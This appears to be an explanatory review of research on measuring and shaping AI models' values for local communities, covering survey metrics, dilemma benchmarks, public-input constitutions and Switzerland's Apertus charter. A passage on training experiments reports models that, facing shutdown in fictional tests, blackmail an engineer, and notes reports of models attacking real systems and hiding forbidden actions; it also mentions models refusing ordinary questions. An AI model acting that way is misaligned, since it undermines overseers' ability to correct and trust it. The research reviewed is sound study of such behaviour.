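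To put a number on the resemblance, researchers calculate a distance between two sets of answers. Suppose 1,000 people on the imaginary island of Tamsey say what should count most when the nurse whose father has had a stroke decides whether to work overseas. Half choose her duty to her father, 20% choose her career, and 30% choose whatever the family agrees. A researcher asks a chatbot the same question 100 times. It picks duty 20 times, career 60 times and the family's agreement 20 times. One common measure, the total variation distance, adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

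D = ½ (|0.50 − 0.20| + |0.20 − 0.60| + |0.30 − 0.20|) = 0.40

A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers match, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Here, 40% of the chatbot's answers would have to change to match the islanders'. If, after local training, the chatbot picked the three options 45, 25 and 30 times, the distance would fall to 0.05.

A smaller distance isn't always what a community wants. A chatbot that always picked duty would give the islanders' most popular answer, but its distance would be 0.50, larger than the career-minded chatbot's. A model scores better by reproducing the islanders' disagreements. Until a community decides whether its model should follow the majority or reflect the range of opinion, nobody can say whether a change has brought the model closer to what the community wants.

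The distance also depends on technical choices unrelated to values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. One of its measures averages the squared gaps between a model's answers and a population's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from Americans when the software chose words with some randomness, and 0.188 when it always chose the most likely next word.

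Even when a version's answers were close to Americans' on average, they were not linked to each other the way people's answers are. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links and found that the model's differed from Americans' far more than any two of the countries' differed from each other.

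Wording matters too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested leading models from 2024 and found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number in place of words, often shifted answers more than countries typically differ. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, took this further with twelve models and ten survey questions. For each model and question, they calculated a ratio of noise to signal:

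NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the researcher repeats the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much it varies with rewording, and σ_culture is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The noise (σ_seed and σ_prompt) exceeded the signal (σ_culture) in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. On a map of countries' values, changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but moved another by only 0.1. Every model that answered enough questions still landed in the self-expression half of the map, so the broad Western leaning was stable even though a model's exact position was not.

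A more basic problem is that these questionnaires assume that a person's answers reflect a lasting trait. They often include both a statement and its opposite, because some people agree with almost anything. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' answers to the two kinds of item and concluded that the models' apparent consistency came mostly from a tendency to favour one end of the scale. Models may also recognise what a question is testing. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers rewrote questions to make their purpose less obvious. Coherent personality profiles weakened in all eight models, and value profiles weakened in five.

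Abstract questions can mislead researchers about people's values too. *LKValues* (2026) reports that in a pilot for its Sri Lankan survey, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it when a question described a concrete situation. The paper suggests that the term was unfamiliar to them.

### Dilemmas

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 224 short, concrete scenarios, which are closer to what people bring to an assistant. Each scenario has two legitimate courses of action. Half set obedience against personal freedom, called the emancipative side, and half set sacred against secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on the emancipative or secular side. The scenarios cover every combination of seven topics, eight aspects of these values and four roles. The model's role is to advise someone, act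 as an agent, choose on a person's behalf, or judge what somebody else did.

Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English version at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. The table shows how these changes affected the scores and the models' ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

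| What changed | Effect on scores (scale of 0 to 1) | Rank correlation, emancipative | Rank correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | From 0.573 as an agent to 0.797 as a judge | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | From 0.549 on science to 0.756 on family | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | Average shift of 0.029 (emancipative) and 0.036 (secular) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | No significant shift | 0.97 | 0.99 |

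Didenko and colleagues conclude that models keep their rank order even though their scores move by more than 20% of the scale. Their results support this for changes in language and temperature, but less well for changes in role. The rankings were more consistent than chance in every test, and some of the movement between roles comes from using different scenarios for each one, but a correlation of 0.35 is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, whereas models in the middle of the table moved by 9 to 14 places. T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th out of 20 for emancipative values in one role and 4th in another.

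Researchers can therefore use the test to say that one model leans further towards personal freedom than another, if both have answered the same scenarios and their scores are far apart. They can't treat a score of, say, 0.67 as a measure of the model's values, because a different mix of roles and topics would have produced a different score. They also can't use the test to show how close a model's values are to those of any country's people, because no people have answered the scenarios.

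These limits are a problem for studies of local governance because two versions of one model, trained on different constitutions, would probably rank close together, where the order is least reliable. Comparing their answers scenario by scenario, in the role the community cares about, would be better. The effect of role on the emancipative score ranged from 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max, so a model that gives the nurse advice her family would recognise might have different priorities when it applies for jobs as her agent.

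The fixed order of the two options is another weakness. Didenko and colleagues put the emancipative or secular option second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would look more emancipative and secular than it is. A pilot found no large effect of order, but its surviving records don't include the details.

A model's apparent values may depend on how they are measured. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used 5,144 situations and asked models to rate possible responses one at a time, choose between two, and write their own. The order of the options affected the choices of all 18 model set-ups that met the study's standards for that test. The study also ranked Schwartz's ten values by how strongly each model favoured them. The typical correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices,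 0.43 for ratings and written answers, and 0.50 for choices and written answers. In one situation, a model gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight comparisons, and then wrote mainly about safety and regaining control.

Written answers are the closest to real use, but they have to be scored. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, since one pair of automatic scorers agreed on the leading value for only about a third of the answers. An LLM judge is cheap but has its own biases. Chetvergov and colleagues also found that models strongly preferred their own earlier answers, which is a good reason not to let a model judge itself. Community members are slower and more expensive, but they can best judge whether advice reflects their priorities.

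### Tests against a written rulebook

If a community has written a constitution, researchers can test whether the model follows it. OpenAI has done this for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that cover 225 of the document's clauses. In one, a developer has told a chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, so a compliant reply contains one haiku even though the user asks for three to choose from.

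Each conversation comes with a short note on what would count as complying with the Spec. The model under test writes a reply, and GPT-5 Thinking grades it using the Spec and the note. The grader gives five scores from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. To check the notes, researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked into cases where the grader disagreed with those labels.

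GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, while two later models passed 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against reading too much into these figures, because the tests are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. They consider comparisons between models more informative, but these also require caution, because OpenAI has changed the Spec since it trained the older models, and the model with the highest score also graded the tests. It may not have favored its own answers, but a second grader from another company would help to check.

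A community could build the same kind of test for its own constitution. Its members would need to write the notes, or the grader would decide what counts as respecting elders. The result would show whether the model follows the rules, but not whether the rules changed anything. Almost any assistant would pass a test of "the chatbot should be honest" before it had seen the islanders' constitution. To measure a change, researchers would have to give the same test to a version of the model trained without the constitution.

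### People's values in concrete cases

A model that follows a constitution may still not reflect people's priorities, because people may not apply their general principles consistently. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, from October 2026, tests this with Re³Culture, a dataset covering more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. The researchers checked that participants had lasting ties to their culture and recruited people of different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

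Participants filled in Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires, then chose situations to respond to, using only those they rated as realistic, important in their culture, and likely to bring out differences from other cultures. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer, once for themselves and once according to what they thought their community expected. Their responses cover more than 6,000 situated questions.

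The researchers then checked whether people whose questionnaires put one value above another, such as tradition above self-direction, ranked the two the same way in these situations. The order matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because an AI model had to assign each value that people named to one of Schwartz's ten, and its mistakes would tend to pull the result towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, and far below it in questions about personal life choices. The nurse's decision is about both her family and her own life, so a questionnaire would be a poor guide to what she would put first.

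People's choices between two answers are not much better evidence. The researchers examined 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an existing dataset of chats with language models in which users explained their preferences. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. Even in the quarter of cases where the answers' values differed most, the share was 10.4%. These figures probably understate the role of values, because some people may call an answer helpful when it fits their values. Still, if islanders ranked two replies to the nurse, a model trained on the rankings might learn more about being useful than about the islanders' priorities.

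People can agree on an answer without agreeing on values. Two participants in Singapore both thought neighbours shouldn't press one another to set the air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. One put educating people with facts first and the responsible use of resources second, while the other put people's freedom to choose first. Because their priorities differ, they might well disagree about the next case.

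It also matters whose values a model is compared with. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures, so a model could move closer to the average Singaporean's values while moving further from those of many Singaporeans.

The study's appendices compare nine general-purpose models, including versions of GPT, Grok and DeepSeek, with five regional ones: two Japanese, two Korean and Singapore's SEA-LION. A third group is 22 versions of one Qwen model, each trained on a dataset for one of the four countries. By default, the models matched the communities' values poorly. Asking them to play a member of the culture improved the match for both regional and general models, but a random subset of the community's own sample still matched the full sample much more closely. Role-play also brought the models closer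 to what people thought their community expected than to what people personally valued, and closer to adults under 45 than to older adults. Models playing islanders would therefore be a poor substitute for real islanders in a test.

Role-play brought general models closer to people on Hofstede's questionnaire but did not consistently do so on the open-ended questions, so a developer could improve a model's survey results without improving its advice.

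### The standard of proof

To credit a community with a change in a model's values, researchers have to rule out other causes. SEA-LION and GPT-5.5 differ in size, base model, training text and developer, so researchers could learn little about local governance from a difference between their answers. In a fair test, all versions have the same base model and training, and only the part that the community governs varies. The 22 Qwen versions come close because they share a base model and training settings, but the amount of data ranged from 222 to 2,060 examples.

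For Tamsey's constitution, a good test would need at least three versions of the model:

| Constitution used in training | What a comparison with the Tamsey version would show |
|---|---|
| Tamsey's, written by the islanders | — |
| The company's own | Whether the islanders' constitution made any difference |
| Another island's, of similar length and style | Whether the difference reflects Tamsey in particular |

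The other island's constitution matters as a comparison because almost any document written by ordinary families might lead a model to mention parents more often. If the neighbours' text brought the model just as close to Tamsey's priorities, the islanders' own contribution would have made little difference.

Researchers also need to train each version several times, because training involves chance. Suppose three models trained on Tamsey's constitution put the family first in 58%, 62% and 66% of cases like the nurse's, and three trained on the company's do so in 55%, 59% and 63%. The averages differ by 3 points, but models trained on the same text differ by up to 8. With only one model of each kind, a researcher could have found that Tamsey's model put the family first 11 points more often than the company's, or 5 points less often.

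Asking each model more questions would not solve this, because it would only measure the same few models more precisely. Similarly, Didenko and colleagues point out that treating 30 near-identical answers to each scenario as independent would have made their results look about 5.5 times as precise as they were.

Researchers should test the models on situations that islanders recognise, in the role the assistant will have. They should word each situation in several ways and show any options in both orders. Some prompts should leave out the island's name, since users often will. The models should write advice in their own words. Islanders from different groups should then score the advice without knowing which version of the model wrote it, and researchers should report each group's scores separately. LLM judges from several developers could score more answers, once researchers have checked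 the judges' scores against the islanders'.

Refusals need a separate count, because a model that stops answering hard questions has changed without moving closer to anyone's values. One of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested declined to answer questions about abortion and homosexuality no matter how they worded the prompt.

The test should also include situations that the constitution doesn't mention. A model that consults the family about jobs overseas because a clause requires it has learned a rule. If it also consults them when someone asks about selling the family's land, its priorities have changed more broadly. Both would count as changes in behaviour, but the broader one is closer to what most supporters of local governance hope for.

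All this is affordable for post-training. Three constitutions with three training runs each make nine models, and researchers can adapt a released model by training a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged, as the Re³Culture team did. Repeated runs are much harder for a national model built from scratch, because no government will pay to train one several times just to measure how much the results vary. For choices about pretraining text, the best available evidence will usually come from smaller models, such as the four that Tice and colleagues trained, and researchers will have to judge how well it applies to large ones.

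## Does public input change a trained model?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Members of the American public supplied the principles for one model, and the other used Claude's constitution at the time. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports the results. Both models had the same base model, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, settings and random seeds, so any difference between their answers should come from the constitutions or from chance.

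### From votes to principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, though not by race. All of them had read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this requirement had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution.

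The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by group-aware consensus, which is high only if every opinion group tends to agree. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they added statements in ranked order until the public's constitution had 95 too. The lowest score included was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so this is roughly the score of a statement with 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training, for example changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

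Matching the number of ideas made the two constitutions easier to compare, but it also meant that Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included. Merging similar statements may also have affected the training. Anthropic's constitution repeats itself, using the word "harmless" six times, and an idea that appears in several principles comes up more often when training picks principles at random. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from repetition rather than from what the public wanted.

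The participants agreed with one another about most statements. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as

PI = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

which is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 80% agreeing and 5% disagreeing. The more controversial statements, which Suresh and colleagues noted were left out, are the ones on which the public might have pulled the model somewhere new. About half the concepts in the public's constitution were already in Anthropic's.

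The rest differed mainly in emphasis. The public's principles focused more on being objective and impartial, giving answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities. More than half of them encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's mainly discouraged bad behaviour.

### Less bias, but less like Americans

The change of constitution had almost no effect on the models' abilities, or on how helpful people found them:

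| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, judged by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are calculated from the results of head-to-head contests. The 22-point gap on harmlessness means that people would pick one model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant, and it is unclear which model it favours because they label the scores "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the table. Since they treat a higher score as better in the text, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution probably did slightly better.

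Social bias changed more clearly. In the BBQ test, a model is given a short text and a question that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. For example, the text might mention a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi, and the question might be who struggled with the phone. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including age, race and religion, and the drop was comparatively large for disability.

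All nine bias results point in the same direction, but they come from one pair of models, because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. A lucky run could lower all nine scores at once. Using the same random seeds doesn't rule this out, because the two models start to learn from different choices as soon as the constitutions disagree, and small differences can then grow. The researchers also didn't train a model on a third constitution, written by a different public, to show whether the content mattered.

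Huang and colleagues used OpinionQA, a set of American opinion survey questions, to check how closely each model's answers resembled those of people across the political spectrum. With a constitution written by Americans, the model's answers became 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. This looks like a failure, because one might expect such a constitution to make a model answer more like Americans.

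The likely reason is that the model declined to give an opinion more often. Suppose 60% of Americans favour a policy and 40% oppose it. A model that takes each side half the time is at a total variation distance of 0.10 from public opinion. If it declines to answer 20% of the time and splits its other answers evenly, the distance doubles to 0.20, even though the model still favours neither side.

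This is compatible with the model doing what the public asked. The participants had said how a chatbot should behave, rather than what they think about politics. Someone with strong views on taxes may still want a chatbot, like a schoolteacher, to stay out of the argument. A researcher who judged the experiment only by an opinion survey would have concluded that public input made the model's answers less like the public's.

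The model did discuss some sensitive subjects. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. It also argued against legalising murder when asked about it, while the other model was more inclined to refuse to discuss it. These differences fit a constitution that values objectivity and evidence. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how often an ordinary user would notice a difference.

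Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They didn't weight the principles or say what should happen when two of them conflict, so training left those decisions to the model. If the nurse on the imaginary island of Tamsey asks about working abroad, the most supportive answer may not be the most objective one, and a public that had approved both qualities would have had no say in which came first.

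The experiment is decent evidence that changing a constitution can change a model's manner, its willingness to answer, and perhaps its biases. It hardly tested priorities, such as family versus career, so it is weak evidence about them.

### What the companies did with the results

Anthropic is known to have used little of the public's constitution in its products. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the research led the company to add one principle, on respecting disability rights. That principle's effect is hard to isolate because Claude 3 differed from earlier models in many other ways. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution of 2026.

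OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to connect public input more directly to the Model Spec, the document that governs the company's products. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant received between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. All participants could read English, but they could give their explanations in their own language.

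A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The ranking model might have agreed with people nearly 80% of the time even if it had never seen the Spec. OpenAI had already trained it on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. To measure the Spec's effect on agreement, OpenAI would need to run the same model without the Spec, or with another company's rules.

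OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response from a much larger group of participants.

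OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside as wrong in principle or impractical. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they affected the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which developers and users can't override. The changes OpenAI didn't adopt fell mainly into two areas, apparently political persuasion and erotica. OpenAI worried that looser rules could allow mass manipulation, and pointed out that the people who judged single answers hadn't been asked to consider such effects or children's safety.

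Those concerns are sensible, but OpenAI settled them internally. A deliberative forum could have put them to the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had intended. It also didn't test whether the changes affected a model's answers.

A rule in the Spec doesn't guarantee that models will follow it, since OpenAI's own tests found that its models broke some of the rules. Comparing an old model under the old Spec with a new model under the new one wouldn't show what the public had contributed. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system of the previous May. It thought most of the improvement came from better training, but some might have come from changes to the rules. Only a comparison like Anthropic's, in which nothing but the rules differed, could separate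 the two. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, so a later round could include such a comparison.

### Answers nobody can vote for

Rankings avoid some of the vagueness of principles, but people can only choose from the answers in front of them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this limit is serious.

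The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For each request, participants chose between a Llama model's usual answer and three answers the researchers had prepared to differ in their values. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

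People's preferences differed a lot within every country. Almost all of the 21 language models gave secular answers that favoured self-expression when given the same requests in English. Only 41% of the participants had preferences within the range of the models' answers. Some models leaned towards the opposite values in Hindi, but developers collect most preference data in English.

The usual way to get several answers for people to compare is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one that favoured security. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, since it can change the wording without changing the values.

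Some simple algebra shows why more votes won't help either. Suppose people choose between two replies to the nurse according to how useful each one is, *u*, and how far it puts family first, *f*. If *w* is how much the islanders care about family, the standard model of preferences gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(u(a) − u(b)) + w(f(a) − f(b))])

If both replies tell her to put her career first, f(a) − f(b) is zero and *w* disappears from the equation. An island whose residents care deeply about family would then vote the same way as one whose residents don't care about it at all. From a million votes, the reward model would learn which career advice islanders find most useful, but nothing about *w*.

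Zhang and colleagues tested what this does to training by trying to train two Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. With answers sampled in the usual way, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the originals about half the time, no better than chance. Using the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, made little difference.

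They then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Of these sets, 60% contained a traditional answer and 53% contained one favouring security. Models fine-tuned on the sets beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The original models could already write traditional answers but rarely did so unless asked for variety. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference data shifts a model's stances only if the paired answers differ in substance.

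In these training tests, a GPT-4o judge, rather than human voters, chose the answer closer to the target value, and the same judge scored the trained models. The aim was to find out whether a set of answers contains enough variety to learn from, and this is a fair way to do that. It doesn't show that a community's real, inconsistent votes would shift a model as far.

The researchers have since collected real votes for others to use. Their Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree.

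When a model is prompted for "diverse values", the model still determines what counts as diverse. It might generate religious, secular, cautious and ambitious answers for the nurse but omit the family meeting that the island's custom requires, so islanders would need to write some of the answers themselves.

Collective Constitutional AI may have had a similar limit. Participants could propose any principle, but much of the training consisted of choosing between pairs of model-written answers. A principle has little effect if both answers satisfy it equally well. Huang and colleagues also trained both models on the same set of harmful requests, and think that requests chosen to suit the public's principles might have worked better. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much a public constitution can change a model.

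### The reasons behind a vote

Even a well-chosen set of answers doesn't show why people prefer one. OpenAI's researchers tried to capture the reasons in the same study that informed the changes to the Spec. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

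The criteria often conflict. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version, limited to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, is easier to use but favours the dominant view.

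To score an answer against the full dataset, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it meets:

contribution = average rating × n^¼

where *n* is the number of people who rated the criterion. They then divide the total by the highest possible score. The small exponent keeps popular criteria from swamping the rest, but it gives individuals a surprising amount of weight. A criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8. One that a single participant writes and rates at 10 contributes 10, since other participants never see it.

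The scores still predict preferences. Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs, so they predict a group's preferences better than an individual's.

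The researchers also scored five existing versions of GPT-5, but they trained none on the criteria. All scored above 50%, and a version that more readily complies with harmful requests scored lowest. The researchers warn that a model trained to maximise such a score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. For example, it could mention the nurse's father in a sentence to satisfy the islanders' criterion, then give her the same career advice as before.

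OpenAI had earlier funded another way of collecting reasons. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial with 500 people sampled to represent the US population. A chatbot asked them what mattered in difficult cases, such as a user wanting advice about an abortion, and turned their replies into short descriptions of values. Participants then voted on whether moving from one value to another made a person wiser, and the votes linked the values into a "moral graph". The trial ended there, so a developer would still have to train a model on the graph.

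### Whether principles carry over to new situations

Reasons may matter a great deal for training. A constitution can cover only a few of the situations users bring to an assistant, so its effect depends on whether the model applies the constitution's principles to the rest.

Anthropic has run the most informative experiments on this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios in which they pursue a goal and have an unethical way to achieve it. In one, a model that is about to be shut down finds out that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the unethical option in three such scenarios:

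| Extra training | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training the model on examples of the right action in nearly identical situations had surprisingly little effect. Including the reasons for the action worked much better. Examples of the model advising other people worked best, although they looked least like the test and contained a tenth as much text. They improved the model's behaviour when it faced a dilemma itself. This is encouraging because *GYROval* found in its dilemma tests that models' priorities can differ a lot between advising and acting.

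The constitution mattered to the result. Claude wrote the advice examples by drafting answers to users' dilemmas, then rewriting each one to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers trained the model on the unrevised drafts, it made the unethical choice 19% of the time, barely less often than with no extra training.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. However, that round used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it wasn't a hard test of whether the effect would last.

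These results suggest that a community's principles could influence a model's answers to questions nobody had thought to include. They also suggest that a list of one-line statements, which is what Polis produces, is a poor starting point. If islanders vote for "the chatbot should remind people of their duties to their parents" and the developer has to supply the reasons, the developer decides much of what the principle means. A daughter whose parents treated her badly could get a different answer depending on whether those reasons are about gratitude, practical care or obedience. Explanations like those in CoVal, or those annotators gave for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, could help a community supply its own reasons.

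But Kutasov and colleagues tested behaviour that almost everyone condemns, such as blackmail, which both Tamsey's constitution and its neighbour's would forbid. The experiments didn't compare two constitutions that disagree, so they can't show that a model would learn one community's way of weighing family against career and apply it to a question about selling the family's land. Kutasov and colleagues also note that their methods grew out of Anthropic's models and training, and may work differently elsewhere.

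A later assessment from the same company is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models and investigates their failures, which by December 2026 included attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

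The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the test failed to carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's results show that better methods can reduce this problem, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that it persists in newer models despite those methods. Kutasov and colleagues have stronger evidence on what training can do in a controlled experiment, while Lindsey is better placed to describe how recent models turned out.

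A community should therefore assume that its principles will affect the model's behavior in situations similar to the training examples, and test its behavior in all others. It also can't rely on the reasons a model gives. Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so advice that mentions the family may not have depended on the family. Changing one detail of a question at a time would be more informative. If the nurse's father is healthy in one version of her question and seriously ill in another, a model that shares the islanders' priorities should give different advice.

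Collective Constitutional AI provides the nearest thing to evidence that a model trained on a publicly written constitution learns something broader than the rules themselves. The public asked for a model that adapts to disabled users, and bias fell on a related but different measure, stereotypes about disabled people. The public's principle may have caused this improvement, but bias also fell on the other eight dimensions, so the cause could equally have been the public's emphasis on objectivity, or chance.

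## Do locally built models hold local values?

In Anthropic's experiment, the public supplied a constitution and the company made every other choice. The Swiss researchers behind Apertus controlled the whole process, from choosing the training text to the last round of training, and they wanted the model to reflect Swiss values. If building a model locally gives it local values, the effect should be easiest to find in Apertus. Singapore's SEA-LION is a poorer test because, as Sanders and Schneier point out, its recent versions are mostly adapted from Google's and Alibaba's models.

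### The Swiss AI Charter

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team built the first two Apertus models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team wrote a charter of 11 articles, a little over two pages long, to guide post-training. The charter drew on what the team considered Switzerland's constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for several languages and cultures.

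Several articles could come from any AI company. For example, the model should give accurate answers, refuse harmful requests, and admit to being an AI. Others sound more Swiss. Under Article 7, the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions to central ones, and gradual change to abrupt change. It should also avoid taking sides too soon (Article 3) and consider effects on future generations (Article 9).

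Most of this is about how to discuss a disputed question, and little of it favours one answer. Suppose the nurse on the imaginary island of Tamsey asks Apertus whether to leave her sick father for a job overseas. Article 5 requires the model to be open about the conflict between her values and wary of steps she can't undo. Article 8 requires it to support her own judgement. No article ranks duty to parents above or below a career. Suggesting that she ask the hospital to hold the post fits the charter better than telling her not to feel guilty, but that suggestion would fit equally well in a country where most people put careers first.

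The team then recruited 163 Swiss residents through an online panel and a university laboratory, and analysed the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Participants read each article as a "hypothetical principle" and said how far chatbots should follow it. The team reports an average agreement of 97.3%, which excludes the 5.7% of answers that were neutral or unsure. With those included, 91% of answers were "always" or "usually" and about 3% were negative. The rates listed for the individual articles average 96.4%, slightly below the headline figure.

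Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the results give them confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. But participants saw no rival principles, and hardly anyone would object to a chatbot being accurate or courteous. If the survey had asked them to choose between a chatbot that looks for consensus and one that says plainly which side has the better case, it would have revealed more about their priorities. The team also surveyed nobody outside Switzerland. If 97% of Danes or Brazilians would approve of the same articles, the charter may well describe how people almost anywhere want a chatbot to behave.

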